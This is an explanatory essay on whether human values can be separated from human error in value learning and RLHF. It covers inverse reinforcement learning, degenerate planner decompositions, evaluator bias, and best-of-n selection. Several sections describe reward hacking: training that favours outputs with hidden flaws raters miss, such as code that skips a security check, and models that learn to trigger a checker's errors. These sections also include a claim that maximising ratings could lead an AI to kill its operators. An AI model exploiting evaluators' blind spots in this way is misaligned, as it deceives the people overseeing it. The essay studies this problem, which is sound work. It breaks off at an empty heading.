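# Can human values be separated from human error when AI systems exceed their evaluators?

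## Inferring what people want from what they do and approve

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to work out from evidence what people want, so that a machine can act on it. Some of the evidence is behaviour, such as how a person drives or shops, and some is approval, such as which of two answers a person rates higher. Both are hard to interpret because people make mistakes. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended did not want to lose it, but the list of her moves alone does not show which were blunders and which she meant. Spectators can tell because they also have a view of what chess players want and how they tend to go wrong.

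A program that only had to imitate the player could copy her mistakes. As the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has stressed, a program meant to play better than she does has to pursue her aims without repeating those mistakes. Developers face the same problem when they train AI systems on human ratings and hope for output better than the raters could produce.

### Rewards, policies and planners

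The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *policy* determines what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for someone. Designers usually write the reward function, and an algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with behaviour and infers the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, given a driver who brakes for pedestrians and keeps to her lane, the task is to find the rewards under which driving like that is the best she could do.

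People plan badly, forget things and hold false beliefs, so what they do is not always optimal for what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy. In symbols, $p(R) = \pi$, where $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy. An observer can see at most $\pi$, and needs some idea of $p$ to infer $R$ from it.

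Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models behave as people would like, is a version of the same inference. Evaluators compare two outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which scores outputs and uses the scores to predict the evaluators' choices, and train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. The only behaviour observed here is choosing one output over another, but the reward model is still an attempt to infer whatever lies behind that choice.

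### The noisy chooser

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, and do so more reliably the bigger the difference. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula, which for two outputs A and B amounts to

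$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\beta$, the rationality parameter, sets how consistently the evaluator picks the option with the higher score. With $\beta = 1$, she picks A 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 95% of the time when it leads by three. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows her chance of error approaches zero. Developers adjust the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

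The Boltzmann formula has a respectable defence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it for a person who settles for good enough, by fixing how far her choices fall short of the best option on average and assuming nothing else about her. Current research, such as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), still starts from the formula.

But the formula treats error as noise that cancels out over many comparisons, whereas systematic errors recur in the same direction on the same kind of case and do not cancel out. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. Readers learn that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be a bank teller and an active feminist.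 Most people choose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Suppose 70 out of 100 evaluators make this mistake when they compare two model answers. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 points, at $\beta = 1$. Adding ten thousand evaluators of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around this gap but not the gap itself. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either, because the wrong answer scores higher at any positive value.

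*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of inferring what people want from irrational behavior. When the inference used the correct model of a person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes hindered it and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational harmed the results far more than any difference between types of irrationality did. One simulated person crosses a grid while planning only a few steps ahead. She goes for the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is beyond her planning horizon. A Boltzmann-rational model allows only for noise, so it can explain her route only if she values the bottom reward nearly as much as the top one, or more.

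So the harm came more from using the wrong planner than from irrationality itself. Armstrong and Mindermann examined the natural remedy, which is to learn both the planner and the reward function from the data.

### Every reward function fits every policy

In the easiest case, the observer already knows how the environment works and the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Watching her for longer would teach the observer nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann, who analyse this case, call a planner and a reward function *compatible* with the policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some compatible planner exists. The proof is to choose the planner that returns this person's policy whatever reward function it is given. A reward function that gives a high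 value to wasp stings therefore fits her behaviour as well as one that gives a high value to comfort.

Behaviour does not determine the planner either, because any planner that can produce the observed policy does so for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. They also point out that the probability of the observed behaviour under a given reward function is an average over planners, weighted by how plausible each planner is, so it cannot be calculated until somebody chooses the weights.

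A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat. A small case shows what kind of cheat. An evaluator reads two answers, A and B, and picks A. At least three accounts of her fit:

| Account of the evaluator | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | A |
| She wants B but chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | B |
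| She is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns "A" whatever the rewards | Either |

Each account predicts her choice perfectly, so showing her the same pair again would not distinguish between them. Asking her whether she really prefers A is of limited help, because her "yes" is also behaviour, which a perverse or indifferent planner can produce as easily as it produced the choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann build the same accounts for a whole policy and call them degenerate decompositions. The *indifferent planner* returns the policy whatever the reward function, and is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The *anti-greedy planner* reverses the sign of both the greedy planner and its reward function. It seeks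 the lowest immediate reward, and the person's actual behaviour now has a reward of −1, so the policy is the same as before. For a single comparison, the greedy pair amounts to "she wants A", which seems sensible. Over a lifetime it is absurd, since it implies that she has never made a mistake and that the chess player wanted to lose her queen.

More plausible accounts of what people want also conflict, and these are the ones that matter for RLHF. Suppose an evaluator chooses answer A, which is fluent but contains an invented reference, over answer B, which is dull but accurate. She may want fluent answers, or she may want accurate ones and take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Her choice fits both accounts, and it fits even more if she has also misread what the answers contain.

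Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on how badly a machine that guesses wrong can do. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a possibly false reward signal. The bound is on *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten under the same true reward function. If nothing restricts how the signal relates to the truth, then for every policy there is a possible true reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret any policy could have.

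The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, in which every reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$. Take ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, in an environment where any total from 0 to 10 is achievable. A policy that earns 8 under one reward function earns 2 under its reverse, so its regret is 2 in one case and 8 in the other. A policy that earns 5 in both cases has a regret of 5, half of the maximum of 10. No policy can guarantee a lower regret, because its two earnings always add up to 10 and the signal is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor reads its maximum whenever the robot stands in the shower. The sensor may be broken there, but the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

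This result describes a worst case without estimating how likely it is. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because they allowed every possible connection between signal and truth. Few people would consider the mirror-image hypothesis likely, and one might expect a general principle of good reasoning to rule it out.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, which scientists use to favour simpler hypotheses when many fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann defined simplicity precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Before seeing any evidence, an observer with a simplicity prior gives more weight to planners and reward functions with shorter programs.

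Adding an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate decomposition. The indifferent pair has a planner that returns the policy whatever the input, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair has a reward of 1 for actions that match the policy and 0 for all others, and a planner that searches for the highest reward. Negating the reward and making the planner search for the lowest one gives the anti-greedy pair. All three pairs have programs within a small constant of the minimum length.

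The minus signs cause a more serious problem when somebody has found the right planner and reward function for a person. Negating both gives a pair with a program of nearly the same length that makes the same predictions but assigns the person exactly the opposite values. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, and the minus signs add three bits, the person's actual values would be only eight times as likely as their reverse. The reversed pair might even have the shorter program.

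These proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so someone could rig a language in which the right pair has the one-character program "0". Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by calling a language reasonable only if the small operations above are short in it, which seems fair for any language that people actually use. They also tried other measures. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent pair, or the greedy pairs if the planner may inspect the program behind the reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. Introducing a shorter essay by Armstrong on the same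 idea, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it suggestive, but does not think it clearly covers the regularisation techniques that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models.

To conclude that a simplicity prior leads away from the truth, one has to show that the decomposition people would recognise as reasonable is substantially longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, and their arguments for it are informal. A reasonable decomposition has to contain a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition would have to specify the size of this effect and why it was larger for chocolate than for wine. People also seem to differ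 on what counts as a bias. They disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for inferring values from behaviour.

I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 doubtful whether these arguments reach the conjecture. They show that the reasonable decomposition is complicated, and the conjecture is about whether it is more complicated than the shortest program for the policy. Human behaviour is itself complicated. If it comes about because people really do have certain values and pursue them in certain flawed ways, then the shortest program for the behaviour might well run through those values and flaws, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the truth. What survives without the conjecture is the near-tie. Simplicity alone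 cannot give a confident verdict against the degenerate pairs, or against a person's values turned upside down.

A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed a few obvious further assumptions for choosing between accounts of what a person wants. If a man goes into the kitchen, picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, this seems enough to rule out every account on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to discard but a great many wrong ones remain, and that anyone who keeps adding information until only the right one is left has in effect written it out by hand. The reader thought the remaining wrong ones would be a small share. The exchange did not settle how many assumptions are needed, but both sides were adding them, including the assumption that a man who did not stab himself did not want to.

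### Two milder ambiguities

Researchers had known long before this that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward function, but the older problems are much less serious. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call one of them *representational* ambiguity. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This is harmless because the order of preference and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. A similar ambiguity arises in RLHF, where the formula for the noisy chooser contains only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in scores, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating $\beta$ therefore requires a known reward function.

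The other ambiguity comes from observing too little behavior. A person who walks past a café may dislike coffee, or may be heading somewhere better. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* ambiguity. They show that an observer who can design the agent's environments needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function, up to its units. Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

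Without that assumption, observing the person in new environments no longer helps. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has in effect already seen the person in every situation, and the degenerate decompositions fit the person's behavior in all of them. The evaluator who chose A over B can also compare A with C and B with C. If she ranks by what she wants, these choices will reveal more about her ranking, but they will not show whether she ranks that way.

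### Why ratings worked anyway

People nonetheless judge each other's motives and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples include noisy rationality and the working rule behind RLHF that the answer evaluators prefer is probably better.

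That rule is false as a general claim about people, but it has been useful. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a model of a noisy chooser can approximate many known systematic biases if researchers estimate $\beta$ from data, and that setting $\beta$ too high is the more harmful mistake. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference based on the Boltzmann formula tolerates many kinds of departure from it, whereas inference that assumes perfect choice tolerates no departure from that assumption. The positive results of Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that the signal is trustworthy in some known set of states and false in at most a limited number of others.

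Ratings of ordinary outputs come reasonably close to meeting those conditions. An evaluator who compares two summaries of a short article, or two recipes, can usually see which is better. Her errors are mostly random, so they average out across ratings. When evaluators share a bias, a developer can often spot it by reading the winning answers, since the developer can judge them too, and then rewrite the instructions. Nobody involved takes the degenerate accounts seriously, so they never come up.

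High average accuracy is not enough for the rule to hold, though. Suppose evaluators choose correctly in 95% of comparisons, but the other 5% are all of one kind, on which they reliably choose the worse answer. The reward model will then learn the right order everywhere except on that kind, where it will learn the reverse. As long as people can judge most outputs, such sets of errors are small and somebody has a fair chance of noticing them. They grow as outputs become harder to judge, and the reward model's fit to the ratings doesn't reveal them, because it measures agreement with the evaluators.

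## Why doing better than people seems to require a model of their mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs assume an observer who already knows everything a person would do. Christiano makes the same assumption in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. He calls it easy because the machine has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine does not have to find her exact values, since any reasonable description of any reasonable approximation to what she wants would count as a solution. Christiano still considers the problem wide open, and very tough even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

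Machine-learning projects usually fail for lack of data or computing power, but here the machine has enough of both. If nobody can say how to extract a person's values even under these conditions, more behavioural data and faster computers will not help.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Suppose a program can predict every move that the chess player who left her queen undefended would make. If it plays those moves, it will lose the queen whenever she would. Going from 99% to 100% accuracy makes the program a closer copy of her but doesn't improve its chess. Christiano writes that more accurate models lead only as far as human mimicry.

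To play better than she does, the program has to depart from her policy at some moves, and an error model gives it a reason to choose those moves. If the model includes a tendency to overlook long diagonals when she is short of time, it marks certain moves as mistakes and by implication treats the others as reflecting what she wants. All of the improvement over imitation comes from this division, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

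The usual way of building models does not produce a model of people's mistakes. Machine learning selects models by how well they predict, and an account on which a chess player lost her queen by mistake predicts the same moves as an account on which she meant to give it away. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many such accounts fit the same behavior. Christiano makes the more practical objection that engineers have a dependable method for improving predictions, but it doesn't show them how to separate the good part of a person's decisions from the bad part.

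Writing the error model by hand does not look promising either. Existing models are very simple, such as random noise in the observations of a person's behaviour, or the noisy chooser, whereas real decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would probably be reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for.

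He allows an exception for narrow domains. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, so a simple error model is approximately right for driving. He expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company.

Chess is another exception, because its rules determine who won. Developers can train programs on wins, so the programs play far better than people without any model of human error. Christiano's argument applies to tasks where human behaviour or judgement is the only standard available. Automatic checks can take some tasks out of that group, though fewer than one might hope, because the checks have gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checks. In one of them, an automated search for loopholes found, for 28.5% of the programming tasks sampled, a software fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

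### From behaviour to judgement

RLHF seems to avoid the need to model human mistakes, because it learns from what people approve rather than from what they do. Most people can recognise a good novel without being able to write one, and a mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found. As long as evaluators judge reliably, training on their judgements can take a system past human performance without an error model.

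The argument applies again where evaluators' judgement fails, because the most accurate reward model predicts every rating, including the mistaken ones. To get outputs better than evaluators can recognise, developers need to know which ratings to disregard, and they cannot learn this from how accurately a model predicts ratings.

Lacking an error model is also a bigger problem when developers copy an evaluator's judgement than when they copy behaviour. A developer with no error model for a surgeon or a driver can still imitate them and get a system that performs at about the expert's level and makes familiar mistakes. A copy of an evaluator's judgement only scores outputs, and training pushes another model towards whatever scores highest, so nothing keeps the result at the level of a competent person. The developer can return to imitating human work, but then has to give up the better-than-human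 output that was the goal.

Correcting the ratings also becomes harder. Developers can correct a bias that evaluators share about recipes or short summaries because they can judge those well themselves. If neither evaluators nor developers can see a flaw, nobody can supply a corrected label without help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this furthest in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that an AI more capable than people will search options they don't consider, and that its outputs take effect through a world they only partly know. People therefore can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He adds that if people could fully understand an AI's plan before it was carried out, the AI would be much weaker than people in that domain.

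That last claim is too strong if it covers every kind of output. A proof or a crossword answer can be hard to find and easy to check. Yudkowsky has in mind plans powerful enough to change who controls the world's future, and the claim is much more plausible for plans whose effects spread through a whole society over many years. The difficulty therefore depends on how far a system's outputs exceed what people can *judge*, and that gap may be much smaller than the gap between its outputs and what people can produce.

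### Choosing the best-looking output

An evaluator who is usually right may not be good enough if the training process searches hard for outputs that she likes. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is to generate several outputs and keep the one she scores highest. Suppose that 99 outputs in 100 are sound and that she scores them accurately. Their values follow a standard normal distribution, so about two thirds lie between −1 and 1, and only about one in 32,000 exceeds 4. The other output in 100 has a hidden flaw, so she scores it +4 when its true value is −5. It might be a program that runs fast because it skips a security check.

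This evaluator is very accurate by ordinary standards. If she compares two outputs at random, she goes wrong only when exactly one of them is flawed, which happens about 2% of the time. But her accuracy on random pairs says little about the output that wins:

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average apparent value of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
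| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.5 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 4.0 | −4.7 |

With ten outputs, the chance that at least one is flawed is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or a little under 10%, and the evaluator almost always picks a flawed output when there is one. With a thousand, at least one is practically certain to be flawed, and the evaluator avoids picking a flawed one only in the 3% of cases where some sound output looks better than +4.

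She misjudges one output in 100 in every row, and the selection process brings that output to the top.

A moderate amount of selection helps. The average true value of the winner is highest, at about 0.93, when the evaluator chooses from eight outputs, so a developer who knew this would stop at eight. Developers do something similar in RLHF when they penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. But the winner's apparent value keeps rising well past eight, so the developer can't tell from the evaluator's scores alone when the winners start getting worse, and needs at least some true values to find that point.

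The result depends heavily on how good the flawed outputs look. If they looked like +1, choosing the best of a thousand would almost never pick one, because the best sound output would usually look like +3 or so. The result also depends on whether the model produces flawed outputs at all, because RLHF adjusts a model gradually and can't reinforce a kind of output that the model never produces. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often real training finds and exploits such errors.

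### Are raters' errors just noise?

Yudkowsky expects flaws of this kind to be common because, as he writes in *AGI Ruin*, human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that includes regular errors predicts ratings better than one that leaves them out. The best explanation of human ratings is therefore a description of human psychology that correctly predicts high scores for the cases that fool people. A system that perfectly learned how people rate and perfectly maximised their ratings would seek out those cases, and Yudkowsky concludes that it would kill its operators.

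The claim that regular errors end up in the reward model is hard to dispute. The argument depends much more on the assumptions that the reward is "perfectly learned" and "perfectly maximised", and actual training achieves neither.

An optimistic reply comes from *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a staged dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir. Simplicia points out that neural networks can tolerate enormous numbers of wrong labels, and can learn to read handwritten digits even from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings should then cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance.

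In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took a standard set of images of the digits 0 to 9 and added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by luck, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. Networks trained on this data still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. The random labels don't consistently favour any wrong answer, so their effects roughly cancel out and the network learns from the small excess of correct labels. Noisier data required more correctly labelled examples to reach the same accuracy, 10,000 at fifty noisy labels per correct one compared with 2,000 at ten.

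A theorem describes the limit of this tolerance. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, consider noise that turns the right label into each wrong one with equal probability. They prove that certain networks, given enough data, approach the best accuracy that any classifier could reach, provided that the probability of a wrong label is below

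$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels. That is 90% for ten digits. It is exactly the point at which the right label stops being more common than each of the wrong ones.

An RLHF comparison has only two possible labels, so the limit is 50%. If evaluators were right 51% of the time on every kind of comparison, enough ratings would in principle reveal the right order. But high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that evaluators are usually right on every kind. The evaluator in the selection example judges 98% of random pairs correctly but gets nearly every pair that contains one flawed output wrong. Most labels for those pairs are therefore wrong, and a network that learns the majority label will learn the error.

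Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise with a pattern, in which the wrong labels for a digit favoured particular other digits. The networks did about as well as before until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. This counts against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's claim, since the errors were regular and easy to describe but did little damage below that point. But it doesn't show that networks can overcome errors that most evaluators make.

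The noise in these experiments also did not depend on the individual image. A badly drawn 4 was no more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one, so the network could not learn when a label would be wrong. Human errors often do depend on the item. An invented reference fools people when it looks scholarly, and a model can learn to recognise that look. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, includes some artificial tests of this difference. In one version, the strong model could easily reproduce the weak supervisor's errors, and in another the errors were random. The structure of the errors, as well as their number, had a major effect on the results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* conjectures that how easily errors can be imitated may be very important, and it expects superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors.

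Label-noise experiments also differ from RLHF in where the inputs come from. Researchers test a trained digit reader on ordinary digits, and nobody searches for the scribble it most confidently mistakes for a 7. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the outputs that the judge scores, so it can drift towards the judge's mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues assumed that their noise came from a random process rather than an adversary. Reinforcement learning is closer to an adversary because it searches for high scores, although nobody intends any deception.

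Even so, reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a language model learned mathematics from a checker whose verdicts were reversed on 40% of the questions. The model scored 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were correct. This tolerance varies between models, and another model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

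Systematic errors affect training differently from random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do arithmetic, using a checker that had the right answers, and then added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but did not much change the final accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero.

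The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side, and training levelled off. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at first, yet the model ended up worse. These were crude errors researchers had planted in a program, and people's mistakes are subtler and less consistent. But the experiments test the label-noise reply in the case that matters, where a model can learn to trigger the mistakes. The reply holds for random errors but fails for errors that recur on a recognisable kind of output.

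### What more evaluators can fix

If random and shared errors are this different, hiring more evaluators should help a great deal with one and very little with the other.

If we remove the hidden flaws from the selection example and the evaluator instead misreads every output by a random amount as large as the typical spread in quality, choosing the best-looking of a thousand outputs still yields an average true value of 2.3. Averaging the scores of nine such evaluators raises this to 3.1, close to the 3.2 a perfect evaluator would get. If we restore the hidden flaws and nine otherwise perfect evaluators all see the flawed outputs as +4, their average is also +4, and the winner is flawed 97% of the time, as before.

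Real evaluators fall in between, because some people notice what others miss. If each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, a majority of nine will miss it only about 10% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of missing it, the majority will miss it 73% of the time, which is worse than a single evaluator.

The group does better under a rule that rejects an output after a single objection. Nine evaluators who each miss the flaw 60% of the time will then catch it 99% of the time. But if each of them also wrongly objects to 5% of sound outputs, the group will reject 37% of them. So adding people helps when at least some of them can see the flaw and the rule for combining their views gives those people enough weight, but no rule helps if none of them can see it.

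All these figures assume that evaluators miss flaws independently. People who share a training course, a set of instructions and a time limit probably don't. Using AI models as judges does not remove the difficulty, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges carry only about two effective votes. On the usual formula for correlated votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

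this would mean a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44 between any two judges. At that correlation, a thousand judges would still be worth fewer than three independent ones.

### If there are no values apart from the errors

The argument assumes that a person has values which her mistakes obscure, which Christiano himself doubts. It isn't clear to him that there is any good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. He thinks progress in cognitive science is much more likely to reveal that the question was badly defined than to answer it. According to *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), it is similarly unclear how to determine what a machine values from its physical or computational structure. If so, even a complete map of a person's brain might not be enough to determine what she wants.

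For some questions this objection looks right. Christiano's *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* mentions the question of how people should balance their own welfare against that of others. People answer such questions inconsistently, and Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" always lies behind their answers. Where no such notion exists, a machine that fails to find one has not made a mistake. But it will still act, and whoever designs its training will have influenced how.

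Many errors are more ordinary than this. Suppose an evaluator approves a program, later learns that it leaks passwords, and withdraws her approval. We can call her first judgement a mistake without a theory of her ultimate values, because she calls it one herself once she knows the facts. The hidden flaws in the selection example can all be of this kind. So the argument for an error model still holds for mistakes about what an output is or does, even if it fails for some questions about what would be good.

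One could try to cover both by defining a person's values as whatever she would conclude after extensive deliberation, an option Christiano also raises. This gives undefined questions a possible answer, but someone has to decide which kinds of deliberation count. They might accept a month of reading with trusted friends but reject a month of conversation with a very persuasive machine. That decision is another normative assumption, and her present behaviour does not settle it.

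### Following instructions instead

The other way around the problem is to have the AI learn less about what a person wants. It can book her a dentist's appointment without knowing what she wants from life. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* describes a spectrum of approaches. At the ambitious end, an AI learns a person's preferences over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them after her death. At the narrow end, it learns her current subgoals, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new problems. It may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it doesn't try to replace her short-term goals with very different ones that would serve her long-term values better.

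This approach has several advantages. Most of what people currently ask of AI systems is narrow in this sense, and where someone's preferences are inconsistent, the system only has to do as well as a person would. Christiano thinks researchers have been too quick to dismiss the approach. Some narrow goals are powerful, such as staying in effective control of one's AI systems, gaining resources, or better understanding what one wants. A system could use all its abilities to pursue these goals and leave the hard questions of value to its users. People who work with AI assistants on a series of short-term goals might also develop plans they could never have made alone.

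His main reservation is that a narrow system might not be able to provide the long-term plans people will eventually want to use. A sufficiently clever machine could make plans that are significantly better than human ones, but making them goes far beyond correcting errors that people easily recognise.

A narrow goal also needs a judge. If a user asks an AI system to fix a bug without introducing new problems, her request is clear enough without an inquiry into her deepest values. But if the fix opens a security hole that she cannot detect, she will rate it as a success, and training will reward it. The figures in the selection example would be the same if "value" meant how fully an output carries out an instruction.

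Narrow goals reduce the part of the problem that concerns values, but people still face the factual question of whether the system did what it was told. How serious this is depends on the task. Anyone can check whether a dentist has them booked for Tuesday, but it is much harder to tell whether a large piece of software is secure, or whether a company's managers still effectively control the AI systems that run it. The same problem arises if people hope to build up to sophisticated plans with the help of AI assistants, because anyone who relies on an assistant to check a plan needs some way to tell whether it checks well.

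## Learning how evaluators go wrong

Christiano expects a full account of people's mistakes to be about as hard to write as a full account of people, but a developer may not need a full one. If evaluators go wrong in a few known ways, describing those could be enough. If the errors aren't known in advance, a program might learn them from data. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly in small simulated worlds where they could check the answers.

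### Writing the biases in by hand

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two common failings, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, into the planner. It models the inconsistency with *hyperbolic discounting*, a psychological model in which a reward $d$ days away counts for its full value divided by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$, 100 dollars today counts for more than 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts for 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days counts for more than 100 dollars in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when the thirtieth day arrives.

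Their main example is a walk to lunch. Alice sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. If she plans well, neither wanting a doughnut all along nor wanting the café explains her route, since she would have gone to the closer branch for a doughnut or kept walking to the café.

The program compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise, and weighs each by how probable it makes her route. It infers that Alice either acts very randomly or is a "naive" discounter, who doesn't foresee that she will be tempted. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she headed there, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut.

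A "sophisticated" discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues gave the program data on three of one person's lunches, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café after such a detour. The program estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

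These walkers are fictional, so nobody could check what they really wanted, and Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, but this is weak support because the stated margin of error includes an even split. The explanations people wrote for single walks are better evidence. People mentioned temptation, or a mistaken belief that a closed noodle shop was open, and the three explanations they gave most often were also the three that the program rated most probable.

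When a person's bias is modelled correctly, her behaviour can reveal even more about her values than a perfect planner's would. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person moves away from a hole however much she values the rewards near it, so her behaviour reveals nothing about how she values them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference.

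The researchers used the data to choose between accounts of Alice, but they had decided which accounts to include. They left out the perverse and indifferent planners that make the general problem unsolvable. They also defined her preference as what she values before any discounting, which makes her original plan an expression of her values and the doughnut a lapse. One could also say that she wanted the café from a distance and the doughnut up close, and that neither was a mistake. Her route doesn't show which interpretation is right, though most people would probably agree with Evans and colleagues.

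### Learning the bias from behaviour

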